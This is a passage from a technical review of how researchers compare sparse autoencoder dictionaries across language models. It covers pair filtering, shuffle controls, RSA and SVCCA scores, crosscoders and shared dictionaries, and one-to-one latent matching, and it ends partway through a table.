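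The share of surviving pairs should therefore appear next to any score, but it doesn't estimate how many features the dictionaries have in common, because the punctuation filter removes good pairs along with bad ones and lets some wrong pairs through. The share also depends on how well the SAEs were trained. Lan and colleagues trained their own Pythia SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 1% of the number used for the public SAEs, and only 2 to 4% of pairs survived in comparisons that used the SAEs they trained.

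The procedure is partly circular, because it selects latents that behave alike and then reports that they are alike. But it selects them by when they fire, while RSA compares the layout of their decoder directions. Similar firing doesn't guarantee a similar layout. Lan and colleagues found sets of pairs with a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03. The two are still likely to be related, because latents that fire in similar contexts often have similar directions.

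Lan and colleagues also don't make clear how they computed the distances for RSA. They name Pearson correlation as the similarity within each dictionary, but they also say that they computed the RDM with Euclidean distance. The choice probably makes little difference for decoder directions of length one. Euclidean and cosine distance then give the same Spearman score, and Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean entry, which is usually close to zero in a vector with thousands of positive and negative entries. The two versions could differ noticeably if the decoder directions have unequal lengths.

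### Random pairings

The basic control keeps the surviving latents but shuffles their partners. If the shuffled pairs score as high as the real ones, the pairing carries no information about the layout. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a null distribution, the range of scores that chance alone would produce. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compute the p-value from $K$ shuffles as

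$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{real score}\}}{K+1}.$$

For most comparisons, Lan and colleagues used 100 shuffles, and almost all pairs of layers had p-values between 0 and 0.01. Layer 0, the first layer, never differed from chance. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they ran only ten shuffles, at one pair of layers, to limit computing time. By the formula above, ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. But the shuffled RSA scores averaged 0.0004 and the real one was 0.195, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

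Beating random pairings is easy with thousands of latents. In the earlier example of 1,000 latents in 100 topics, the RSA score was only about 0.03. Random pairings would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so that score is still almost 20 standard deviations above chance.

A stricter version would shuffle partners only within each topic. If the real pairing scored no higher than these shuffles, the agreement would be only at the level of topics. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting shuffles this way when items fall into groups, because unrestricted shuffles treat all items as interchangeable.

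The shuffled scores also make it possible to estimate how many directions SVCCA compared, which Lan and colleagues do not state. If it compares one direction from each dictionary, the score is the absolute correlation between two lists of $n$ numbers. For random pairings, this averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(n-1))}$. With two directions from each, the average is about $1.15/\sqrt{n-1}$. Lan and colleagues report shuffled scores for six small groups of latents from Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, each group related to one concept:

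| Group | Pairs | Reported shuffled SVCCA | Expected with one direction | Expected with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The reported values are close to what a single direction would give. The same is true of the larger Gemma-2 comparison, where the reported average is 0.009, while one direction would give about 0.014 and two would give 0.020. The bound in the previous section allowed for about 30 directions in that comparison, but one now looks more likely.

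If this is right, an SVCCA score in these experiments measures only whether paired latents have similar positions along the axis on which each dictionary's directions vary most. A score of 0.94 would mean strong agreement on that axis but would not test any others. Dependence on a single axis would also help explain why the filters have such large effects. A small cluster of unusual latents, such as those for padding, can determine the main axis, and removing them can change it. RSA changes less in such cases because it uses all the distances.

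### Groups of latents about one concept

Lan and colleagues also asked whether latents for related concepts have a similar layout. They listed keywords for categories such as emotions, countries and times, and selected latents whose strongest tokens included one of the keywords. They then compared each group's score with two kinds of random score.

The first control shuffles partners within the group. Most groups passed, but for Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B the 21 pairs of country latents had a p-value of 0.07. Passing shows that the score depends on which latents are paired, but not that the relations between latents are semantic, because several latents often share a word. Of the 24 emotion latents from Pythia-70m, four responded to "free", four to "pain" and three to "smile". If both dictionaries put latents for the same word close together, the correct pairing would score higher than a shuffled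 one even if the relation between pain and joy differed between the dictionaries.

The other control replaces the group with the same number of randomly chosen latents from each dictionary. Every category passed this control at every layer. But unlike the random groups, the real groups have latents that share a topic and also have partners that fire on the same tokens. Two random subsets contain few true counterparts, so they would score low even if topic made no difference.

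One could separate the two explanations by drawing 24 well-correlated pairs from anywhere in the dictionaries, regardless of meaning, and comparing their score with that of the 24 emotion pairs. Lan and colleagues proposed this test and another that uses groups of unrelated keywords, but ran neither. Without these tests, the high scores for concept groups could come from good pairing alone, because the existing controls do not yet show that the dictionaries are more similar for emotions or dates than for other well-matched latents.

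### Two SAEs on the same model

Random pairings give the score expected when there is no relationship. To judge whether a score is high, one also needs to know the typical score between SAEs trained on the same model.

Comparing an SAE with itself gives the upper limit for a score. Lan and colleagues got correlations and scores of 99 to 100% when they did this. This confirms that the procedure can recover a perfect match, but not that it handles partial matches correctly.

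The seed baseline is more useful. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on each layer of Pythia-70m, with the same data and settings but different random initialisations. At matching layers, their similarity averaged only 0.376, measured on the few per cent of latents that remained after filtering. They don't say whether this is an SVCCA or an RSA score. Either way, a large part of the disagreement between two dictionaries can come from the SAEs rather than the host models.

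The TinyStories SAEs also differed only in their seeds, but their SVCCA score was 0.94. The score was the same after halving the number of latents to 8,192, and after reversing the direction of matching between the SAEs. Far more pairs survived filtering, 13,073 of 16,384 in one direction, though the token filter covered only full stops and padding. The host model has a single layer and processes simple stories, and the SAEs used a ReLU instead of TopK. Any of these differences could have raised the score, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

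So there is no general seed baseline. A score for two host models needs a baseline from SAEs of the same design, trained on the same amount of data and put through the same filters. Lan and colleagues did not train second copies of the public SAEs used for their main results. A score above 0.376 for two Gemma models doesn't show that their SAEs are more alike than two SAEs trained on one model would be, because the 0.376 baseline comes from much smaller models and less thoroughly trained SAEs.

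In other comparisons on Pythia-70m, changing the number of latents from 32,000 to 16,000 or 64,000 produced no clear trend, and about 3.5 to 3.9% of pairs survived. Lan and colleagues also compared one of their own SAEs with a public one that was trained on 8.2 billion tokens of different text and used half as many active latents per token. The two were similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost nothing in common at layers 2 and 4. It is hard to see why training data would matter only at layers 2 and 4. Such erratic results would be less surprising if SVCCA compares a single axis, which may differ between the two dictionaries.

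### SAEs on a model with random weights

Two dictionaries could also resemble each other because their host models process the same kind of text, regardless of what the models learned from it. Earlier work found that SAEs produce interpretable latents even on language models with random weights, though mostly for single words. Lan and colleagues therefore randomised the weights of Pythia-70m, except for the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and trained SAEs on the randomised model. These SAEs reconstructed their activations about as well as SAEs on the trained model, explaining 63 to 80% of the variance compared with 70 to 82%.

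The SVCCA and RSA scores between the two kinds of SAE were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. The fair comparison for that 1% is the 2 to 4% of pairs that Lan and colleagues' own SAEs kept when both host models were trained. The usual figure of 20% comes from public SAEs, which had far more training. The low scores are better evidence than the low count, because the seed comparison used SAEs with the same training and still averaged 0.376.

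This result shows that shared text alone isn't enough to make any two dictionaries look alike. A different control would compare SAEs trained on two random models. If both models kept the same embeddings, their SAEs might well learn similar latents for single words and arrange them similarly. A high score would mean that part of the similarity between trained models could come from word statistics and embeddings instead of learned computation. Comparing a random model with a trained one can't detect this contribution.

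### Does the size of a dictionary inflate the score?

Gröger and colleagues argue that many published similarity scores are too high because unrelated representations don't score zero. They prove this for the quantity in the numerator of linear CKA. Take $n$ items with independent random vectors of $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions, where every dimension has variance 1. The sum of squared covariances between the two spaces then averages

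$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}.$$

Each individual covariance is close to zero, but there are $d_x d_y$ of them, and squaring prevents them from cancelling out. Dividing by the corresponding terms for each space gives an expected CKA of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_x\,d_y}{(n-1+d_x)(n-1+d_y)}}.$$

This matters for dictionaries because the number of surviving latents is often close to the number of dimensions. The Gemma comparison in the table of surviving pairs has 3,553 pairs in spaces of 2,048 and 2,304 dimensions. If the decoder directions were random, evenly spread and unrelated between the two dictionaries, linear CKA would still be about 0.38. Directions in real dictionaries are less evenly spread, which lowers this figure, but a raw CKA of 0.4 would still be weak evidence of similarity.

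Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the items and taking the score $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right),$$

so a CKA of 0.5 with $\tau = 0.4$ becomes 0.17. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The raw CKA scores had seemed to show that more capable language models represent the world more like vision models do, with a correlation of 0.86 between capability and similarity. After calibration the correlation fell to 0.45. A measure that counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models kept its correlation of about 0.85. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance, so the p-values alone would have hidden the change.

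The effect of width does not apply to the scores Lan and colleagues report. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, RSA stayed near zero for unrelated representations of any width, and SVCCA was largely unaffected by width because it keeps only a few directions. The shuffled scores for the Gemma models are consistent with this. An RSA score of 0.195 would barely change after calibration.

The second part of their argument does apply. If researchers search through many comparisons and report the best, the null distribution must include the same search. Choosing the best pair of layers matters little for thousands of latents, because their chance scores are tiny, but it matters more for small groups. For a group of 24 feature pairs, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.21. Excluding layer 0, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have 55 pairs of layers, and the largest of 55 independent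 chance correlations for such a group would typically be about 0.5. The real figure is somewhat lower because neighbouring layers are not independent.

The pairing is a much larger search, because it matches each latent with the best of thousands of candidates. Lan and colleagues shuffle partners after this step, so their null distribution doesn't account for it. A full test would instead shuffle whole passages of text between the models, so that the activations no longer correspond, and then repeat every step from the correlations to the final score. Latents that fire often might still be paired in the shuffled data, because they have more chances to overlap. If frequent latents also occupy a distinctive part of each dictionary, these pairs would produce some similarity in layout without any shared features. The same test would show how many pairs survive the filters by chance, which none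 of the existing controls measures.

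## What have comparisons between different models found?

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from several pairs of language models, usually at many combinations of layers. They hypothesized that individual latents would differ between models but that the layout of the dictionaries would be similar up to a rotation, which they call analogous feature universality. The table gives three of their comparisons.

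| Host models | Layers | SVCCA | RSA | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 | about 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 | typically 20% |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | not reported | 7% |

In the two Gemma comparisons, random pairings scored below 0.01 on both measures.

The first row gives a reference point for the second. An instruction-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so the two should share most of their features, yet their dictionaries reach an RSA score of only 0.25. This may be because SAEs that found the same features can still order the many distances between unrelated latents differently. The score of 0.195 for two models of different sizes is low compared with a perfect score of 1, but almost four-fifths of 0.25. The comparison between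 the rows is rough because the first row concerns an older generation of Gemma and a larger share of its pairs survived the filters.

RSA scores are lower than SVCCA scores throughout, but RSA may distinguish layers better. Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version at layers 9, 20 and 31. SVCCA scores were higher for layers closer together, while RSA scores were low for all but matching layers.

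The Llama result is hard to interpret because both the models and their SAEs differ. One model is an instruction-tuned Llama 3 and the other is a base Llama 3.1. Their SAEs differ in design (Gated and JumpReLU) and size, because the library that Lan and colleagues used offered only one SAE for Llama 3. Layer 25 of 32 is also fairly late, and late layers in the Pythia and Gemma models had similar scores, so depth alone could explain the score of 0.30. Isolating the effect of SAE design would require training both designs on both models.

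### Why middle layers score highest

Layers 1 to 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70m were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160m. The last layer of Pythia-70m was closer to late layers of the larger model. The Gemma models showed the same pattern, with the highest scores in the middle and very low ones for layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B.

Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers contain too little content to compare and that late layers are too specialised. They also point out that a feature may be present in more than one layer. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running activation, so a feature that appears at layer 4 may still be there at layer 7. This could explain why one layer resembles several layers of another model, and why the public SAEs for Pythia-70m showed notable similarity between that model's own middle and later layers.

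The quality of the SAEs also affects similarity scores. When Lan and colleagues repeated this comparison within Pythia-70m using SAEs trained on about 1% as much text, some pairs of middle and late layers showed almost no similarity. The model was the same, so a low score for two layers doesn't show that the layers themselves have different features.

### Emotions, countries and months

Lan and colleagues expected the layout of latents for related concepts to be especially similar across models. The table shows their results for Pythia-70m layer 3 compared with Pythia-160m layer 5, and for Gemma-1-2B layer 12 compared with Gemma-2-2B layer 14.

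| Group | Pythia pairs | Pythia SVCCA | Pythia RSA | Gemma pairs | Gemma SVCCA | Gemma SVCCA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

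The Gemma country group was the only one that failed to beat shuffled pairings, even though its score of 0.39 was higher than the 0.30 for the nature group, which passed. This is because the groups differ in size, and a few points line up by chance more easily than many. Shuffled scores rise from 0.06 with 228 pairs to 0.17 with 21. If SVCCA compares a single axis here, as its shuffled scores suggest, the score needed to pass at the 5% level is about 0.43 with 21 pairs, 0.28 with 51 and 0.13 with 228. The country group's failure is therefore weak evidence that the two Gemma models arrange countries differently.

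The Pythia country group has the second-highest SVCCA score in that comparison, 0.72, but an RSA score of only 0.10. The two dictionaries seem to agree on one main contrast among the country latents, but on little else about how close those latents are to one another. The emotion group scores higher on both measures.

Month names have the highest RSA score of any group, 0.76 for 32 pairs of latents in the Pythia models. This might reflect the circular arrangement of months that earlier work found in other models. But there are only twelve months, so some of the 32 latents must respond to the same name, which could raise the score even without a circle. Comparing one latent per month would distinguish between the two explanations.

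### Transformers and Mamba

All of these models are Transformers, which use attention to pass information between tokens. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a Transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M, a language model that has no attention and instead updates an internal state as it reads each token. The two models have the same tokenizer, the same training data and 768 dimensions each. The researchers trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba.

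Wang and colleagues compared the firing patterns of latents rather than their layout. They ran Pythia and Mamba on a million tokens and recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba. These correlations averaged 0.681. Picking the best of almost 590,000 candidates raises this average, so they repeated the search with a random SAE of the same size and sparsity. The average for random SAEs would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Unlike shuffling the pairs after matching, this control includes the search for the best match.

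Over 55% of Pythia latents had a partner with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. When Wang and colleagues ran the same search on individual neurons, fewer than 15% had a partner with a correlation above 0.4.

To measure how much of the remaining difference was due to architecture, they then compared Pythia with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

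| Host models and SAE design | Transformer and Mamba | Two Transformer training runs | Two sets of SAEs on one Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, ReLU | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Small models, TopK | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| 2.8B models | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the first row, retraining the SAEs alone lowers the average correlation from 1 to 0.806. Retraining the host model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by a further 0.044. Retraining the SAEs alone therefore accounts for about 60% of the total drop, and changing the architecture for only about 14%. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates.

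For more than 60% of Pythia latents, the correlation with the matching Mamba latent was within 0.05 of the correlation with the matching latent in the second Pythia model. RWKV, a hybrid of a Transformer and a recurrent network, matched Pythia less closely. Correlations averaged 0.61 when Wang and colleagues searched RWKV for matches to Pythia latents, and 0.49 when they searched Pythia for matches to RWKV latents.

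The best matches were mostly simple latents that fire on a single token. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each latent from its strongest examples, and more complex latents tended to have lower correlations. Two latents for the same abstract theme may respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that only one architecture had, because a low correlation might mean a feature missing from the other architecture, a complex feature or a poorly trained latent.

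Early layers had the best matches because simple latents are most common there. In Lan and colleagues' work, however, middle layers scored highest. These findings are compatible because latents can fire on the same tokens without being arranged similarly.

The two models also arrange their features in a similar order. The best match for a latent in one of Pythia's 12 layers was usually about twice as many layers into Mamba, which has 24. This suggests that features appear at a similar fraction of the way through each model.

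Wang and colleagues also compared how the models complete a repeated pattern. When a text contains A followed by B and later A again, both models tend to predict B. In a Transformer, one attention head records at B that the previous token was A. When A appears again, another head finds that record and copies B. To see how Mamba does this, Wang and colleagues ran it on a text with a different token in place of B, then inserted parts of the internal state from that run into the original run. Inserting the state from layer 17 lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points. Inserting the state from layer 20, the next most important layer overall, lowered it by at most about 2.

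Mamba also stores the link between A and B for later use, but it writes the link into its state one token after B, where a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens brings A and B together. The two models thus follow much the same algorithm but implement it differently. This is evidence of more than similar firing patterns, but it comes from a single task. It also doesn't show that matched latents play the same part in both models, because the experiment replaced whole internal states instead of individual latents.

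### One dictionary for several models

A similarity score doesn't show which features two models share. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) points out the same limitation for vision models. Pairing latents does identify shared features, but the result depends on two SAEs that may have divided the same information into latents differently. The alternative is to train one dictionary on both models.

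A crosscoder does this with a separate encoder and decoder for each model but a single code. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses one to follow features across stages of a model's training. For models A and B,

$$z = \sigma\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W^A_{\text{dec}}\,z, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W^B_{\text{dec}}\,z,$$

leaving out the decoder biases. Training lowers the reconstruction error of both models together. Latent $j$ has a decoder direction $d_j^A$ in one model and $d_j^B$ in the other, so the latents are already paired. To judge whether a latent belongs to both models, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

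$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 or 0 suggests one that only A or only B has.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* describes USAE, a related method for vision models. Its encoder converts an activation from any one model into a code, which its decoders use to reconstruct the activations of all the models. The resulting shared latents range from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects.

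### How joint training can create apparent sharing

These methods avoid pairing, but they also encourage the agreement that researchers want to measure. Suppose a crosscoder has room for one more active latent. A latent for a feature that only model A has would reduce the total error by 1. A latent for a weaker feature that both models have would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, so training favours the shared feature.

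It can also merge two different features. If A has a feature for Chinese politics and B has one for refusing to discuss it, both may be active on largely the same text. A single latent can then represent A's feature with $d_j^A$ and B's with $d_j^B$. The latent's $R_j$ may be close to 0.5 even though the two features are different.

Choosing the active latents jointly creates another kind of false agreement. In some methods, each model computes its own latent values, but all the models vote on which latents stay active, and the rest become zero for every model. Suppose the vote keeps a latent on a fraction $p$ of tokens. On those tokens, its values in each model have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, with no relation between the models. The correlation over all tokens is still

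$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{(1-p)\,m^2 + s^2}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $m = 4$ and $s = 1$, the correlation is 0.94. It comes entirely from the zeros, which the vote puts in the same places for both models.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested for this by letting each model choose its latents independently. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on four models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with one to two billion parameters. The models have different tokenizers, so Ognev and colleagues cut the text into short windows covering the same text in all four. They compared their own method, SharedSAE, with USAE and with SPARC, an earlier method that uses a joint vote.

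| Method | Median correlation, joint choice | Median correlation, each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | not applicable | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs, best partners | not applicable | 0.428 |

In SPARC, the agreement between models disappears when each model chooses its active latents separately instead of by joint vote. The drop in median agreement overstates the vote's effect, because the two medians cover different latents. Only 7,194 latents were active often enough to measure under the joint vote, compared with 31,812 when the models chose separately. Gemma used only about a quarter of the dictionary on its own, and the joint vote mostly stayed within that quarter. Still, the joint-vote median of 0.937 does not reflect the models' disagreement about the rest of the dictionary.

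SharedSAE holds up better because, for half of its training, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four models. It also learns to reconstruct each model's activations from the codes of the others. This training pressure accounts for some of the agreement. In an earlier version, removing it lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698.

The remaining 0.785 does show that the host models share some information. Each encoder sees only its own model's activations, so it couldn't predict when a latent fires in the other models unless its own model contained the relevant information. An SAE trained on that model alone still might not have learned the same latent, because two models can contain the same information but divide it into different features.

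The separate SAEs from Ognev and colleagues give more direct evidence on this last question. On a smaller sample of text, the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.45 between models and 0.77 between two SAEs on the same model. This gap is much wider than the one Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba. Pythia and Mamba had the same training data and tokenizer, and Wang and colleagues searched every layer for matches, while Ognev and colleagues compared one fairly late layer from each model. Some of the similarity between Pythia and Mamba may therefore come from their shared training data.

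### RSA on a shared dictionary

A jointly trained dictionary is well suited to RSA because each latent already has a decoder direction in every model. Ognev and colleagues compared these directions and found an RSA score of 0.31 for latents that all four models use, and 0.00 for shuffled pairs. The SVCCA score was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

The two measures almost agree here, unlike in Lan and colleagues' work. The shuffled scores may explain why. If SVCCA keeps $k$ directions from each dictionary, and $k$ is large but well below the number of latents $n$, random pairings score about $0.85\sqrt{k/n}$ on average. A shuffled score of 0.17 therefore implies that $k$ is about 4% of $n$, or hundreds of directions for a dictionary with thousands of latents. An SVCCA score of 0.34 over hundreds of directions can't be ranked against Lan and colleagues' 0.70, which may describe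 only one direction.

The RSA score is higher than their 0.195 even though the host models come from different families. This doesn't show that these models are more alike, because SharedSAE trained its latents to work in all four. However, the RSA calculation doesn't use the voting rule, so the rule can't have produced the score in the way it produces correlations. Ognev and colleagues regard agreement between decoder directions as weaker evidence of sharing than agreement in firing.

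They also tested whether a shared dictionary works for a model it was not trained on. They trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's reconstructions explained 97 to 98% as much variance as those of an SAE trained for it alone. During this training, the other three models still determined which latents were active about half the time, so some agreement was inevitable. Repeating the test with a randomly initialised model would show how much of the result depends on what the fourth model had learned.

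### Features that only one model has

The bias towards sharing makes it harder for researchers to find differences between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and found no latents that belonged entirely to one model. The 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average $R_j$ of only 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17.

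They therefore built a crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model's exclusive use. In a simulation with known features, it found more features that only one model had, but it usually also labelled more shared features as exclusive. The researchers decide in advance how many latents to reserve, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how different the models are.

*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, warns of the opposite error, in which an L1 penalty can shrink a shared feature unevenly and make it look specific to one source. It accepts a crosscoder's results only if there are at least twice as many specific features as in a null control. Such biases make raw counts of specific features hard to interpret. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends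 each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder learned far fewer latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, but this could reflect the training objective as well as the architecture.

Individual exclusive latents can still be informative if researchers test them. Jiralerspong and Bricken found one in Qwen that controls whether its answers follow the Chinese government's line, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either latent changed its own model's answers as expected, while the same test had almost no effect in the other model. The Qwen latent appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, but the Llama latent appeared in only two. They also say that most of their exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Even a reliable exclusive latent doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may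 encode the Chinese government's position without having a single direction that makes its answers support it.

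## How can individual features be matched?

RSA gives one number for a whole set of paired latents, but a researcher who has found a latent for sarcasm usually wants to know whether another SAE has that latent too. Matching compares latents one pair at a time and counts two as the same if their similarity is high enough. It also lists the latents without a counterpart, which researchers can then inspect.

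### Nearest directions and the 0.7 threshold

When both SAEs come from the same host model, the simplest measure is the maximum cosine similarity. For latent $j$ of dictionary A, with direction $d_j$, it is the cosine with the closest direction $d'_k$ in dictionary B:

$$m_j = \max_k \frac{d_j^\top d'_k}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d'_k\rVert}.$$

Averaging $m_j$ over all of A's latents gives the mean maximum cosine similarity. In an early example of such comparisons, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* built artificial activations from known features and tested whether an SAE could recover them.

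The measure depends on which dictionary comes first. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points this out when comparing GPT-2 SAEs of 768 and 1,536 latents, where one direction gives 1,536 values and the other gives 768. A large dictionary can contain a near copy of every latent in a small one while most of its own latents have no match in the small one.

Researchers usually count two latents as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given latent. But matched latents can still differ substantially. At a cosine of 0.7, the angle between them is 46 degrees, and their shared component makes up only about half of their squared length. In the earlier "Lily" example, the absorbing latent had a cosine of 0.71 with the clean one, so it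 would count as a match even though half of it represents "female".

### One partner for each latent

Several latents in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. To prevent this, one can require a one-to-one assignment $\pi$ that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\big).$$

There are $n!$ possible assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer this method because it treats a shuffled copy of an SAE as identical to the original and never uses a latent twice.

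The best total doesn't always include the best pair. Suppose A has latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday", B has latents for weekdays in general and for months, and the cosines are:

| | B: weekday | B: month |
|---|---|---|
| A: Monday | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A: Tuesday | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both of A's latents are closest to "weekday", so nearest-neighbour matching finds two matches above 0.7. One-to-one assignment maximises the total cosine, so it pairs "Monday" with "month" and "Tuesday" with "weekday" (0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4) rather than the reverse (0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2). Only the "Tuesday" pair passes the threshold, so "Monday" appears to have no counterpart in B, even though its cosine with "weekday" is the highest in the table.

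In practice, such conflicts seem uncommon between SAEs of equal size. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using different seeds, and found that most latents had the same similarity under both methods. The share of latents that counted as matched also hardly changed.

### Checking the encoder as well

The encoder reads from the host model's activation and the decoder writes to it (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*). Two latents could write the same direction but respond to different inputs.

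Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They call a latent shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared. The cosine similarities of the matched pairs formed a high and a low cluster, and pairs that appeared in only one of the two matchings mostly fell in the low cluster. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found a similar pattern when it matched an SAE trained on text from one domain to a general-purpose Gemma SAE. Most pairs with similar decoders also had similar encoders, but a smaller group had inconsistent partners.

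The encoder check can still greatly reduce the share of features that match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% also passed the encoder check.

The encoder and decoder assignments can agree even when the matched latents aren't similar. For example, if each latent has a cosine of 0.3 with one latent in the other dictionary and 0.1 with all the rest, for both encoders and decoders, the two assignments agree completely, but no latent closely resembles its partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* makes this point formally, and its strict matching rate requires high cosines as well as agreement. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched a reference SAE trained on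 500 million tokens rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million.

If only one side is available, the decoder seems to be the better choice. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Matching by decoder worked as well as matching by both sides, and matching by encoder did much worse. However, Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that all its SAEs started from the same random seed. Latents with the same index therefore began training in related positions, which probably helped the matching. The shared seed could also affect other comparisons within Gemma Scope.

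### An average over all pairs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent SAE latents are across training runs. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one assignment:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert d_j^\top d'_{\pi(j)}\rvert}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(j)}\rVert}.$$

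Despite its name, PW-MCC uses no activations. The absolute value in its formula comes from independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. In most SAEs the sign matters because latents only take non-negative values. Two latents with opposite directions therefore change the reconstruction in opposite ways, but PW-MCC would score them as a perfect match.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, compared with the roughly 0.15 expected for unrelated directions. For each SAE design, Song and colleagues selected the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC across three runs, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical value.

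Similarity also varied widely with how often latents fired. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. To test whether latents with higher cosine similarity are also closer in meaning, Song and colleagues generated a description of each latent and had a language model rate how similar the two descriptions in a pair were, using 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity.

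| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Mean rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
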